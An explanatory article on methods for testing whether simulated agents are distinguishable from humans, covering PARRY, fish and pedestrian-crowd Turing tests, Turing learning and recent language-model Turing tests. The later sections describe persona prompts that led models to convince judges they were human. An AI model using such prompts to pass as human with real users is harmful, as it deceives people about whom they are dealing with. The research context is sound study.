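# How researchers test whether simulated agents can be told from humans

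## What it means to be indistinguishable from a human

A simulated agent is a computer program that researchers build to behave like a person. Some simulated agents follow a few written rules, such as a pedestrian in a model crowd who heads for the exit and steers around anyone in the way. Others run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies, and they play social network users, customers with a complaint or survey respondents. Researchers use simulated agents because experiments on real people are slow and expensive, and some would be too dangerous to run, such as setting fire to a full railway station to study how the crowd gets out. A simulation is useful for this only if its agents behave like real people, so researchers need a way to check whether they do.

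Researchers mostly test whether simulated agents are indistinguishable from humans in one of two ways. A population-level comparison compares statistics for many agents with the same statistics for many humans. For example, a supermarket that simulates its shoppers to decide how many tills to open would check whether the simulated queues at five o'clock on a Friday are about as long as the real ones. No individual simulated shopper would need to be convincing. In a discrimination test, a judge sees individuals, or something they have produced, and must say which are human. People do this informally when they wonder whether a stranger's social media account belongs to a bot. A CAPTCHA, the small puzzle websites use to keep programs out, is a similar test with a machine as the judge. Judges in research can be laypeople, experts or classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort new examples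 from labelled ones.

### Turing's game and its first use on a simulation

Discrimination tests descend from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a less vague one. In the first version of what Turing called the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. The test therefore compares two error rates, and the one the machine has to match depends on how well the man deceives. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, which gives the version most people know, where a judge has to tell one human from one machine.

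Turing left the scoring loose. The paper suggests using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics, and it forecasts that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a right identification after five minutes of questioning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, or OECS, describes a continuing dispute about what to make of this. Some writers treat the forecast as the pass mark, some require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human, and some go back to the man and the woman. The choice matters: a machine that interrogators identify 65% of the time passes on the forecast and fails on the chance rule. (Language models have since passed live versions of the game.)

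The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues at Stanford seem to have been the first to use the idea to check a simulation. In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971), they said they knew of no earlier model of human mental processes that had faced such a test. Their program, PARRY, imitated a paranoid patient. It classed each thing an interviewer typed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, adjusted three numbers standing for fear, anger and mistrust, and picked a reply from lists its programmers had written. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without knowing that one was a program. For *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (1972), Colby and Hilf then posted pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the computer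 model. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right, as were 32 of the 67 computer scientists who answered the same question. Both results are close to the half expected from guessing, and Colby and Hilf concluded that expert judges could not distinguish the model from a patient. They added that PARRY would fail if the judges did the interviewing themselves, because its grasp of language was too limited.

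### Three questions that come apart

"Indistinguishable from a human" can mean that a simulated population looks right, that a judge cannot tell one agent from one human, or that an agent matches a particular person. A good result on one of these does not necessarily carry over to the others, as some made-up cases show.

Simulated agents can pass as humans individually but not as a population. Suppose that people leaving a hall choose the left or right door independently, each with a 50% chance, while in the simulation a single coin toss decides for everybody. A judge who sees only one walker can't tell whether it is human or simulated, because both go left half the time. But the simulated crowd is unrealistic, since everyone in it leaves through the same door. A population-level comparison can also miss differences, because it covers only the statistics that researchers chose to compare.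 Suppose that a survey asks for a rating from 0 to 10, and half the humans answer 0 and half answer 10, while every agent answers 5. The averages are the same, but a judge who knows this pattern can always tell a human from an agent by a single answer.

A simulation can reproduce a population's statistics and pass as human to a judge without matching any particular person. If the completed questionnaires from a real survey were shuffled among the respondents' names, the population statistics would not change, and no judge could pick out the fakes, because a human filled in every page. But the file would predict a named respondent's views no better than asking a stranger would. Researchers who simulate specific people therefore compare each simulation with that person's own answers.

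### How often the best judge is right

For a judge who knows exactly how humans and agents behave, a single number settles how well it can do. Let P_H(x) be the probability that a human produces some observation x, and P_A(x) the probability that an agent does. The observation might be one survey answer, one path through a station or one whole conversation. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

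TV = ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

where the sum runs over everything that either could produce. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all.

Give the judge one observation, with a fair coin deciding whether a human or an agent supplies it. The best the judge can do is to say "human" whenever P_H(x) is the larger of the two probabilities and "agent" whenever P_A(x) is. Each possible x then adds half of the larger probability to the judge's chance of being right. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them, and over all x the half-sums add up to 1 and the half-gaps add up to TV. So

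best possible accuracy = ½ (1 + TV) = ½ + TV/2

*Extreme classification* (2026) gives the same result for distributions in general: the best possible classifier beats guessing by exactly half the total variation distance. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), on detecting AI-written text, expresses the result as an error rate, the minimum being half the overlap between human and machine writing.

If 70% of humans and 50% of agents answer yes to a question, TV is 0.2, and the best judge, who guesses "human" after a yes and "agent" after a no, is right 60% of the time. If the judge sees twenty independent answers from the same source, each with the same 70% or 50% chance of being a yes, the best accuracy rises to about 82%. A longer observation that contains the shorter one can never make the best judge worse, as *Who Wrote This?* points out, though how much it helps depends on how the two sources differ.

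Equal odds of seeing a human or an agent also matter. If 95 of 100 accounts are human, a judge who always answers "human" is right 95% of the time without detecting any agents. With equal odds, that judge scores 50%, which is the chance accuracy, or the share of answers that guessing would get right.

Real judges do not know the two distributions, so their accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance. If judges are right 70% of the time, TV must be at least 0.4, since the best possible judge would do at least as well. If they are right half the time, TV could have any value, because a better judge might notice differences they missed.

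Scores well below 50% also reveal a difference. Judges who are right only 30% of the time would be right 70% of the time if they reversed every answer, so TV is again at least 0.4. These judges can separate humans from agents but put the wrong label on each group, as viewers of real and simulated pedestrian crowds did in a later experiment. If every judge separates the groups perfectly but half of them swap the labels, the average accuracy is exactly 50%, the same as guessing would give. To find out whether people see a difference, researchers therefore have to look at how consistently each judge sorts, as well as how often the judges are right.

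### Why a score near 50% settles little

The standard error of a proportion p from n independent trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). If judges get 52 of 100 independent decisions right, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 42% to 62%. Those data are consistent with pure guessing, but also with a true accuracy of 62%, which would mean a total variation distance of at least 0.24. With 1,000 trials, the interval shrinks to about 3 points either side. The PARRY result was much less precise than either of these examples, with Colby and Hilf giving an interval from 35.9% to 66.5% for the psychiatrists. They called the result close to chance, but the upper end of the interval is not far short of Turing's 70%.

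Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 41 replies were independent. All the judges read interviews from the same eight interviewers, and *Validation* (1974), a draft book chapter by Colby, lists only three human patients, one of whom took part six times. If that patient was unusually easy or hard to recognise, the overall result would change.

To support a claim that humans and agents are equivalent, a researcher has to set an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. With a margin of 5 points, the claim succeeds only if the whole confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%. The result of 52 in 100 falls well short of this, so it shows neither a difference nor equivalence. Even 520 in 1,000 is borderline, since its 95% interval just crosses 55%, while the 90% interval that statisticians normally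 use for equivalence tests just fits. If judges are guessing, an experiment needs about 860 independent decisions for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points. Few discrimination tests are that large, and a finding of "no significant difference" in a small test mostly reflects its size.

A pooled score can also hide differences that cancel out. Before the tests in which judges looked for the computer, Colby and colleagues had psychiatrists rate how paranoid PARRY and the patients seemed, without telling them about a program. Excluding ties, PARRY was rated more paranoid in 15 of 35 comparisons, and the team took this figure, which is close to half, as support for the simulation. But PARRY had a strong version and a weak version. The strong version was rated more paranoid than the patients in 11 of 13 untied comparisons, and the weak version in 4 of 22. Colby's team had intended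 the two versions to differ and reasonably counted the contrast as a success. However, the pooled figure doesn't show that PARRY matched the patients, because it averages a version that seemed more paranoid than they did with one that seemed less.

An agent may also pass because the judges could not have detected even a poor one. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, tested this with a deliberately bad agent, RANDOM-PARRY, which chose at random among PARRY's stock replies, whatever the interviewer had typed. Of 69 psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with a patient's, 34 correctly identified the machine, so RANDOM-PARRY did as well as PARRY. Colby wrote in *Validation* that when a poor model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak", which also casts doubt on the original result with PARRY. Researchers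 therefore include a weak agent to check that the judges can detect it. If they can, their failure to detect a better agent is better evidence that it is hard to tell from a human.

When Colby and Hilf asked for ratings of particular qualities, however, the psychiatrists gave RANDOM-PARRY an average of about 4.9 for bizarreness, against 2.4 for the patients, and also rated it higher for thought disorder and for failing to understand language. PARRY itself differed from the patients on seven of twelve qualities. The judges could probably tell the interviews apart but not label them, because a reader who expects paranoid patients to be strange does not know whether the stranger transcript came from the patient or the machine.

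Turing's original design with the man and the woman has another safeguard, which the psychologist Robert Abelson made explicit in a proposal quoted by Colby and colleagues. Judges first try to tell two kinds of human apart, such as men from women. A program then replaces one of the two without the judges' knowledge. The simulation succeeds only if judges beat 50% in both conditions and do about equally well in each. If they correctly identify men 70% of the time but take the program for a man 90% of the time, the program is too male, and if they take it for a man only 55% of the time, it is not male enough. If judges can only guess in the first condition, the experiment provides no evidence in the program's favour.

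### Indistinguishable to whom, and for how long

PARRY's judges read transcripts, and Colby and Hilf expected judges who asked the questions to succeed. Whether PARRY was indistinguishable from a patient thus had no answer until somebody specified the judge and what the judge could do. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, build that dependence into a set of definitions. An agent, for them, is anything that exchanges messages in turns and may behave randomly. In their Generalized Turing Test, an agent A imitates an agent B, and a separate copy of B acts as the judge. With probability ½ the judge faces another B, and with probability ½ it faces A. A passes with tolerance ε if

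Pr[the judge is right] ≤ ½ + ε

In Turing's own game, humans are both the target of the imitation and the judge. A broader version, the Universal Turing Test, allows any agent D to judge, so A is indistinguishable from B only with respect to D. The tolerance ε works like an equivalence margin that has only an upper limit on the judge's accuracy. An imitator therefore passes if the judge is right 20% of the time, even though such a judge separates the two as reliably as one who is right 80% of the time.

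Mitropolsky and colleagues tested this on nine language models available in April 2026, which imitated and judged one another. The choice of judge mattered a lot. In a small pilot with fixed judges, Claude Opus 4.6 could still rank the other models as imitators with a tolerance ε as high as 0.3, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 32B produced no ranking at any tolerance above zero. Restrictions on the judge also mattered. Claude detected Gemini 3.1 Pro imitating it in 22 of 40 trials, but in only 1 of 25 under instructions not to rely on style or ask about identity. Under those instructions, it still accepted every genuine copy of itself.

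The score has to count trials with the real agent as well as trials with an imitator, because a judge may favour one answer. According to OECS, Turing worried about this in 1952, when he described a version of the game in which each member of a jury questions one hidden player. Jurors might say "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. GPT-5.4 showed a similar tendency as a judge. It rejected 36 of 38 imitations by Gemini but also 32 of 39 genuine copies of itself, so the first figure alone would overstate how well it detects imitations. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore define the judge's advantage as half the difference between how often it accepts the real agent and how often it accepts the imitator. For GPT-5.4 facing Gemini, the advantage is about 6 points. With no more than 40 trials of each kind, the 95% margin of error can be as wide as 11 points either way,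 so single pairings support only loose conclusions.

The length of the interaction also affects the verdict. When Gemini imitated Claude, Claude judged correctly 40% of the time with one turn of conversation and 90% with three or more. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, gained almost nothing from extra turns when it judged Gemini. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore define a version in which the permitted advantage depends on the number of turns, n, and they expect it to grow with n. An agent that passes after five minutes of questioning may fail after an hour, and researchers can only find out by running an experiment that long.

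A stricter definition, which Mitropolsky and colleagues call statistical imitation, requires that no judge of any kind could tell the agents apart. For any preceding conversation or mixture of conversations, the distribution of A's next output must lie within a total variation distance of ε/2 from B's. The definition is mathematically convenient, but no experiment can check it, because there are infinitely many possible conversations and the agents might differ in any of them. One of their proofs uses an agent whose copies all store the same password and ask each other for it. An imitator that matched this agent in everything else would fail only when asked for the password, so a judge who never asked for it would not notice a difference. The Generalized Turing Test leaves the choice of questions to the judge, which makes the experiment feasible but means that the strength of a pass depends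 on what the judge asks.

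## Fish schools and pedestrian crowds

Two studies, one of a school of fish and one of a crowd crossing a university hall, each ran a population-level comparison and a discrimination test on the same simulation. In both, the simulated group closely matched the real one on the statistics the researchers had chosen, yet many observers could still tell the two apart. In the pedestrian study, most of those observers mistook the simulation for the real crowd.

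### Two statistics for a moving group

Both studies used the same two statistics, which can be calculated from a single frame of film. Polarization measures how closely the members of a group share a heading. Draw an arrow of length 1 in the direction each member is facing, add the arrows end to end, and divide the length of the result by the number of members, N:

φ = (1/N) |Σ exp(iθⱼ)|

Here θⱼ is the heading of member j, and exp(iθⱼ) represents an arrow of length 1 in that direction. φ is 1 if everyone faces the same way and 0 if the arrows cancel out. The arrows can cancel in a milling crowd, but also in a corridor where half the people walk left and half walk right in orderly lanes.

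Nearest-neighbour distance measures how tightly a group is packed. It is the average distance from each member to whichever other member is closest:

ν = (1/N) Σ dᵢ, where dᵢ = minⱼ √((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²)

Three people standing at 0, 1 and 5 metres along a line have nearest neighbours 1, 1 and 4 metres away, so ν is 2 metres.

The researchers averaged both statistics over many frames, so the order of the frames doesn't affect the result. Shuffling a film's frames or playing it at double speed would leave both averages unchanged, although any viewer would notice the change.

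### Telling real fish from simulated ones

Herbert-Read, Romenskyy and Sumpter (2015), in *A Turing test for collective motion*, filmed groups of 10 to 60 Pacific blue-eyes, a small Australian fish, in a shallow round tank 76 cm across. The fish were about 7.5 mm or 13 mm long, and software tracked each one. The simulated fish were self-propelled particles, points that keep moving and steer according to the neighbours within a certain range.

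The smaller fish were less aligned than the larger ones and kept further apart. Changing one parameter of the model, the range at which the particles respond to each other, reproduced this difference. The model also reproduced how alignment and spacing changed with group size. This population-level comparison is fairly demanding because the researchers could not tune the model separately for each group.

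In the discrimination test, judges saw two windows side by side. In one, ten dots followed the paths of real fish, and in the other, ten dots followed the model. Each judge saw six pairs and tried to pick the real school in each. Eighteen researchers who study collective motion could identify the real schools on their first attempt. The team then put the test online as a game, and 1,775 people played it, counting each internet address as one player. Scores of 0 and 6 were much more common among them than guessing would produce (χ² = 367.7 with 6 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001).

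A judge can tell the groups apart but swap the labels, so a score of 0 is as good evidence of a visible difference as a score of 6. Counting the 0s and 6s still misses some of the people who noticed the difference, because someone who keeps changing their mind about which label fits which group will score like a guesser.

The 119 people who played more than once did better on their second attempt (p = 0.002). Their two scores were weakly correlated (0.24), so they had some tendency to stick with the same labels. But these players chose to return, and if low scorers were more likely to do so, part of the improvement would have happened without any learning, because an unusually low score tends to be followed by one closer to the average.

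Players who got all six pairs right could explain how, and commonly mentioned the smoothness of the paths and the spatial organisation of the group. The two statistics cannot measure smoothness, which depends on how the fish move from one frame to the next. They can also miss differences in how the group is arranged. For example, ten fish in a line 2 cm apart have the same nearest-neighbour distance as five pairs scattered around the tank with 2 cm between partners.

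### The same test with pedestrians

Webster and Amos (2020), in *A Turing test for crowds*, adapted the fish experiment to people. They took real paths from a public dataset of more than 299,000, recorded in 2010 in the Informatics Forum, a hall of about 16 by 12 metres at the University of Edinburgh. A camera 23 metres above the floor took nine images a second as people went about their day.

The simulated pedestrians followed the social force model, which Helbing and Molnár published in 1995 and which many commercial crowd simulators use. The model treats each person as a particle. Attractive forces draw it towards its destination, and repulsive forces push it away from walls and other people. Webster and Amos ran the model with its default settings in an open-source program called Vadere. For each of six real clips, which showed between 104 and 194 people, they gave the simulation the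 same number of people and the same distributions of entry times, entrances and exits. A single program then drew both crowds from above as filled circles with arrows for headings, so viewers could judge them only by their movement.

In the first trial, 384 undergraduates at Northumbria University watched six pairs of 30-second films side by side and marked the real crowd in each pair. They averaged 1.6 out of 6, or 27%. A student who guessed would have a 1/64 chance of getting every pair wrong and the same chance of getting every pair right, so about 12 of the 384 students (3%) would be expected to get one of these two scores. Instead, 154 students (40%) did, with 140 scoring 0 and 14 scoring 6.

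Students evidently differed in which label they attached to which kind of movement, and many of them kept the same labelling for all six pairs. If they had simply shared a leaning towards the wrong answer, each with an independent 27% chance of being right on each pair, about 16% would have scored 0 and probably nobody would have scored 6. In fact, 36% scored 0 and 4% scored 6.

Webster and Amos also checked whether the side-by-side display had caused the mistakes. They showed the same twelve films one at a time to 156 engineering master's students, who labelled each as real or simulated. The students averaged 4.47 out of 12 (37%), better than in the paired trial but well below the 50% expected from guessing.

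### What the students took for artificial

The students' written comments show what misled them. Webster and Amos focused on the students who had scored 0 in the paired trial. The most common remark, which 72 participants made in some form, was that sudden or random changes in movement gave away the fake crowd. Another 22 thought that real people avoid each other while simulated ones collide or overlap. Seven expected real people to move with more purpose, and one of them wrote that "the real ones knew where they were going".

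The participants had the behaviour of real and simulated crowds the wrong way round. The real people in the Forum changed direction abruptly, passed close to one another and stood around in groups. The simulated pedestrians walked smoothly to their exits because the software had chosen their routes, and they kept their distance because the model pushed them apart. Webster and Amos (2019) concluded in *A Turing Test for Crowds*, a preprint covering only the paired trial, that, at least to laypeople, "realistic crowds are not believable (and vice versa)".

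This is a problem for studies that ask people which crowd looks better. In *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation* (2026), for example, 50 participants compared crowds from two generators and were asked, among other things, which was more realistic. Most answers favoured the new method. This is evidence that its crowds are believable, but the Northumbria students, asked to make the same kind of comparison, would have preferred the social force model to real crowds. *Assessing the perceived realism of agent grouping dynamics for adaptation and simulation* also notes that viewers do not always perceive real crowd data as more real than a simulation.

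### Did the statistics really match?

To check the simulation against the data, Webster and Amos simulated 20 real clips 20 times each. Nearest-neighbour distances were similar in the real and simulated crowds, and the real crowds were only about 2% more polarized, so Webster and Amos called the two kinds of crowd "essentially indistinguishable in those terms". They suggested that the small difference might come from groups of people leaving a lecture together, since their simulation had no groups.

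The simulated pedestrians averaged 1.63 metres per second and the real ones 1.17. The simulated pedestrians rarely met an obstruction, so they could accelerate to their top speed. If Webster and Amos had included walking speed among their statistics, the simulation would have failed the population-level comparison.

The difference on screen was probably smaller. The camera's capture rate varied, so Webster and Amos adjusted the playback speed of the clips to bring the average in line with normal walking, but they did not report the speeds in the finished films. They argued that the difference in speed had not affected the students, who had complained about rapid movement in the real crowd even though it was the slower one. That is plausible, but they did not test it with matched speeds. Changing the playback speed multiplies every speed in a clip by the same factor, so it can equalise the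 averages but cannot remove stops and starts.

A longer list of statistics would not solve the problem. Because the statistics are calculated from the films, a difference in any of them proves that the films differ, but films that match on all of them may still differ greatly in other ways.

Whether simulated and real statistics match also depends on the situation in which researchers collect them. Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, tested four models of guppies with a robot fish that interacted with live ones. For each model, they trained the robot in simulation to lead a simulated guppy from one goal to the next, then had it try to lead real guppies in 18 trials of 15 minutes. If a model is accurate, the robot should reach about as many goals with real fish as with simulated ones. The researchers measured the gap with the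 Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the simulated results would have to shift to reproduce the real ones. It was 51 goals for the simplest model, 35 and 30 for two models with more elaborate rules, and 8 for a neural network trained on guppy movements. However, the neural network's simulated guppies still differed less from one another than real guppies do.

### Camera errors, students and experts

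The students in the crowd study may also have detected errors in the tracking. The software sometimes misread a person's direction for a moment, which made the arrow on the screen flick. Webster and Amos therefore added flicks to the simulation, giving each simulated arrow a 15% chance at every time step of turning by up to 45 degrees. They had no reliable way to measure the errors in the real data, so they set the amount by eye. They wrote that the added noise had no effect on how people saw the simulated crowds, but they reported no trial without it.

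Amos and Webster's follow-up, *Crowd-Sourced Identification of Characteristics of Collective Human Motion* (2022), removed part of this problem by drawing arrows only on people who were moving, because tracking errors made the arrows of stationary people flicker. The 232 participants, recruited through social media, viewed single clips online. They were right only about 30% of the time, so flickering arrows on stationary people cannot be the whole explanation. The original students were mostly young men studying computing or engineering, and Webster and Amos had speculated that video games had shaped their idea of a crowd. The new result makes it less likely that those students were unusual.

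Four months later, 50 of the online participants watched six clips they knew were real and then judged 18 new ones. Their average score rose from 27% to 60%. They recognised 63% of the clips from the social force model and 59% of those from a second motion model, so they must also have been right about roughly 59% of the real clips. Answering "simulated" every time would have scored 67%, since 12 of the 18 clips were simulated, but the participants did not do that.

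It is less clear that the training clips caused the improvement. After the first test, the website showed participants how many real crowds they had correctly identified. A participant who saw that they had found one out of six could do much better next time just by swapping the labels. A comparison group that repeated the test without watching the training clips would have helped separate the two explanations.

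Webster and Amos had proposed using experts in crowd dynamics as judges. If the experts could identify the real crowd, researchers would ask how they could tell, add the missing feature to the simulation and try again with new experts. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the feature mattered. It is encouraging for this approach that the 18 fish researchers succeeded, but people who study collective motion have presumably seen many simulations and might have recognised the model instead of the fish.

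Pike and Burman (2023), in *Simulating individual movement in fish*, used live sticklebacks as judges. Each fish could approach either of two animated sticklebacks, one following a real fish's path and the other a path from a model. The reported statistics correspond to a 17–15 split among 32 fish, as expected if they had no preference. About 25 of 32 preferred the model to a deliberately stilted animation, so the fish were at least sensitive to crude differences. But a fish may notice a difference without preferring either animation, and a 17–15 split is also consistent with a true preference of almost 70%.

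The right judge depends on what the simulation is for. A film director needs a crowd that convinces ordinary viewers. Amos and Webster point out that emergency planners will usually be satisfied if a simulation roughly predicts how long a stadium takes to empty, even if its pedestrians look wrong. Neither crowd experiment tested such predictions, and the authors limit their findings to people going about everyday business.

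### Replacing the observer with a classifier

Herbert-Read and colleagues suggested that players' answers in their game could be used to improve the fish model. Li, Gauci and Groß (2016) automated a version of this idea in *Turing learning*, in which the judges are classifiers that evolve alongside the models.

Turing learning starts with a population of candidate models and a population of classifiers. Each model controls an agent, which leaves a record of its movements. Each classifier receives records from the real system and from the models, and labels every one as genuine or counterfeit. The score of model j is the share of the N classifiers that it fools:

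r_m(j) = (1/N) Σ mᵢⱼ

where mᵢⱼ is 1 if classifier i labels the model's record genuine and 0 otherwise. A classifier's score is the average of two rates, the share of genuine records it accepts and the share of counterfeits it rejects. The algorithm keeps the best models and classifiers, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats the process. Generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced independently in 2014 to generate images, work on essentially the same principle.

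Li and colleagues tried this on robots whose rule they already knew, so they could check the answer. Each robot has a sensor that detects whether another robot is straight ahead. If it detects none, the robot drives backwards in a circle, with its left wheel at −0.7 of full speed and its right wheel at −1.0. If it detects one, the wheels run at 1.0 and −1.0 and the robot spins on the spot. A group following this rule gathers into a cluster. In simulation, one robot among eleven followed a candidate model, and the classifiers received data on how fast each robot moved and turned over ten seconds, but not its sensor readings. After 1,000 rounds, the best models from 30 runs recovered the four wheel speeds with average errors between 0.01 and 0.07. In ten shorter runs with physical robots, the median values were −0.65, −0.99, 0.99 and −0.99.

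A more conventional method would look for the model whose speeds have the smallest squared difference from those of the real robots at each moment. Li and colleagues proved that this gives the wrong answer here. Let X be the speed of the model's left wheel and Y that of a real robot's. The two robots meet others at unrelated times, so X and Y are independent, and the expected squared difference is

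E[(X − Y)²] = (E[X] − E[Y])² + Var(X) + Var(Y)

The model can eliminate the first term by having the right average speed and the second by never changing speed. A robot that ignores its sensor and always drives at the average speed therefore gets the best score. A perfect copy of the real robot varies as much as the original, so its error is twice as large. The real robots detected nothing ahead 91.2% of the time, which makes the average speed of the left wheel −0.7 × 0.912 + 1.0 × 0.088, or about −0.55. When Li and colleagues ran the conventional method, it settled on about −0.54 whether or not there was another robot ahead. A classifier could easily reject a constant-speed robot, because the real ones switch between two speeds.

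Li and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 14,641 rules covering the whole range of possible wheel speeds. For most of the evolutionary process, the classifiers that scored highest were right only 62% to 80% of the time on this test, while others in the same populations exceeded 95%. Most of the models were by then very similar, and the top classifiers had specialised in detecting those, so a model that fools them has passed a rather narrow test. Classifiers also cannot detect differences that don't appear in the data they receive. In an earlier version with a single agent, Li and colleagues let the classifiers control the stimulus the agent responded to, so that they could bring out behaviour that passive observation might miss.

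## Live conversation with a hidden human and a hidden machine

Unlike the students who judged films of crowds, who could only watch, the judge in a live conversation chooses what the agent has to respond to and can follow up a strange answer with a harder question. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) gave judges this freedom in more than 1,400 short games with four language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that works by matching keywords. Judges picked the most successful agent as the human more often than they picked the real person it was competing with, which makes the result harder to interpret than an ordinary pass.

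### Two chats side by side

For the main experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Most participants played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness, whom another judge had to tell apart from the machine.

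*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), a preprint by Jones and Bergen, describes a test in which the judge had two text chats on a split screen, knowing that one was with a person and the other with a machine. Both had to try to persuade the judge that they were the human. Everyone sent one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the judge chose the one they thought was human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. The software delayed each machine reply by about 0.3 seconds per character, plus some time for reading and thinking, so that speed would not give the machine away.

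The machines were GPT-4.5 (February 2025 version), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024), GPT-4o (August 2024 version), and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and Llama played some games with a persona prompt and some without one. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% of 107 | 76% of 147 | 73% |
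| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 | 21% |

Judges choose which of the two is human, so their accuracy is 100% minus the share of trials in which they pick the machine. They were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona and 77% of the time against ELIZA.

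Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the judges could detect a poor agent, as Colby and Hilf had done with RANDOM-PARRY. Unlike PARRY's judges, these judges passed the check, so they were not just guessing. ELIZA is easy to detect, but the judges could also detect modern language models. They identified the human in 79% of games against GPT-4o and 64% of games against GPT-4.5 without a persona. Some of those who mistook ELIZA for the human had reasons for their choice. One wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude", and another thought that an AI would not know how to be unhelpful.

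### The persona prompt

Both prompts included the rules of the game, a digest of recent news and some facts that the participants would know, such as how much the study paid or which psychology courses were running. The prompt without a persona added only that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt described a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, doesn't know much about the world and doesn't try very hard to seem human. The model was to leave out apostrophes and the full stops at the ends of sentences, use a little slang and keep most replies under five words. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73%, and Llama's rose from 38% to 56%.

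The instruction to be brief also limited the evidence the judges had. The median conversation had eight messages, about four from each side. If GPT-4.5 followed its instructions, a typical judge saw perhaps twenty words from it before deciding.

Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models on visitors to their public website and picked the combinations that did best. They then measured the win rates on new participants, so this selection did not inflate them. But one could object that people, not the model, worked out how to seem human. Jones and Bergen reply that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions, and that a language model with none would fail trivially by admitting to being an AI. They add that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That is a good answer if the question is whether someone can build an agent that passes, but it doesn't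 show that the model could have passed unaided. Jones and Bergen accept that the failures without a persona matter. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model credible as a human. It proposed a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, hesitates, forgets details, is sometimes evasive or sarcastic, and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. In May 2026, 36 people in Finland each questioned this agent and a human side by side, in Finnish. The researchers had expected the judges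 to beat chance, since models see much less Finnish than English in training, but 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the true accuracy of the judges who decided could be anywhere from about 34% to 69%. The result is weak evidence that people cannot detect the agent, but it suggests that a model can now write a persona about as useful as the one Jones and Bergen selected.

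A single persona that passes as human is of limited use for a simulation. If a researcher filled a model social network with agents using Jones and Bergen's prompt, they would all be terse 19-year-olds. Each might pass in a five-minute chat, but anyone who compared the group's ages or message lengths with those of real users would immediately be able to tell they were simulated.

### Students and paid participants

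The students were more accurate than the Prolific participants against all six machines. The gap was about 20 points for Llama, with or without the persona. Whether Llama with a persona did better than real people therefore depends on the group. Prolific participants picked it as the human in 65% of games, significantly more than half, and students did so in 45%. Even the students' result is not good evidence that they couldn't detect Llama, because its 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55% and so is consistent with judges who find the human 64% of the time.

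Jones and Bergen suggest that the students benefited from common ground, since they could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. Students also asked more logic and maths questions, while Prolific participants more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. This difference in questions can't fully explain the students' higher accuracy, though, because they were more accurate with all but one type of question.

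The two groups differed in their human witnesses as well as their judges. Students compared the machine with another student, while Prolific participants, whose average age was 39, compared it with another Prolific participant. If students were easier to recognise as human, perhaps because they could answer the questions about campus, accuracy would have been higher in the student group even with the same judges. To separate the two effects, researchers would need games in which students judge Prolific participants and Prolific participants judge students.

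Within each group, participants' age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use had no consistent effect on accuracy.

### Why 73% is not indistinguishability

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73% of the time, but they would have picked it about half the time if they could not tell it from a human. As with the pedestrian crowds, many judges responded to a real difference but labeled it wrongly. If each pair of chats counts as one observation, the total variation distance between pairs with the human on the left and pairs with the human on the right must be at least 0.46.

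The judges' confidence also suggests that they noticed some difference between the human and the machine, since otherwise it would have been unrelated to their accuracy. More confident judges were more often right against ELIZA and GPT-4o, but more often wrong against GPT-4.5 with the persona.

Jones and Bergen think the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or departs from the judge's idea of an AI, and that a machine can do both better than a real person. They argue that this need not count as a failure, because if two people competed as witnesses, judges might well find one person's manner more convincing.

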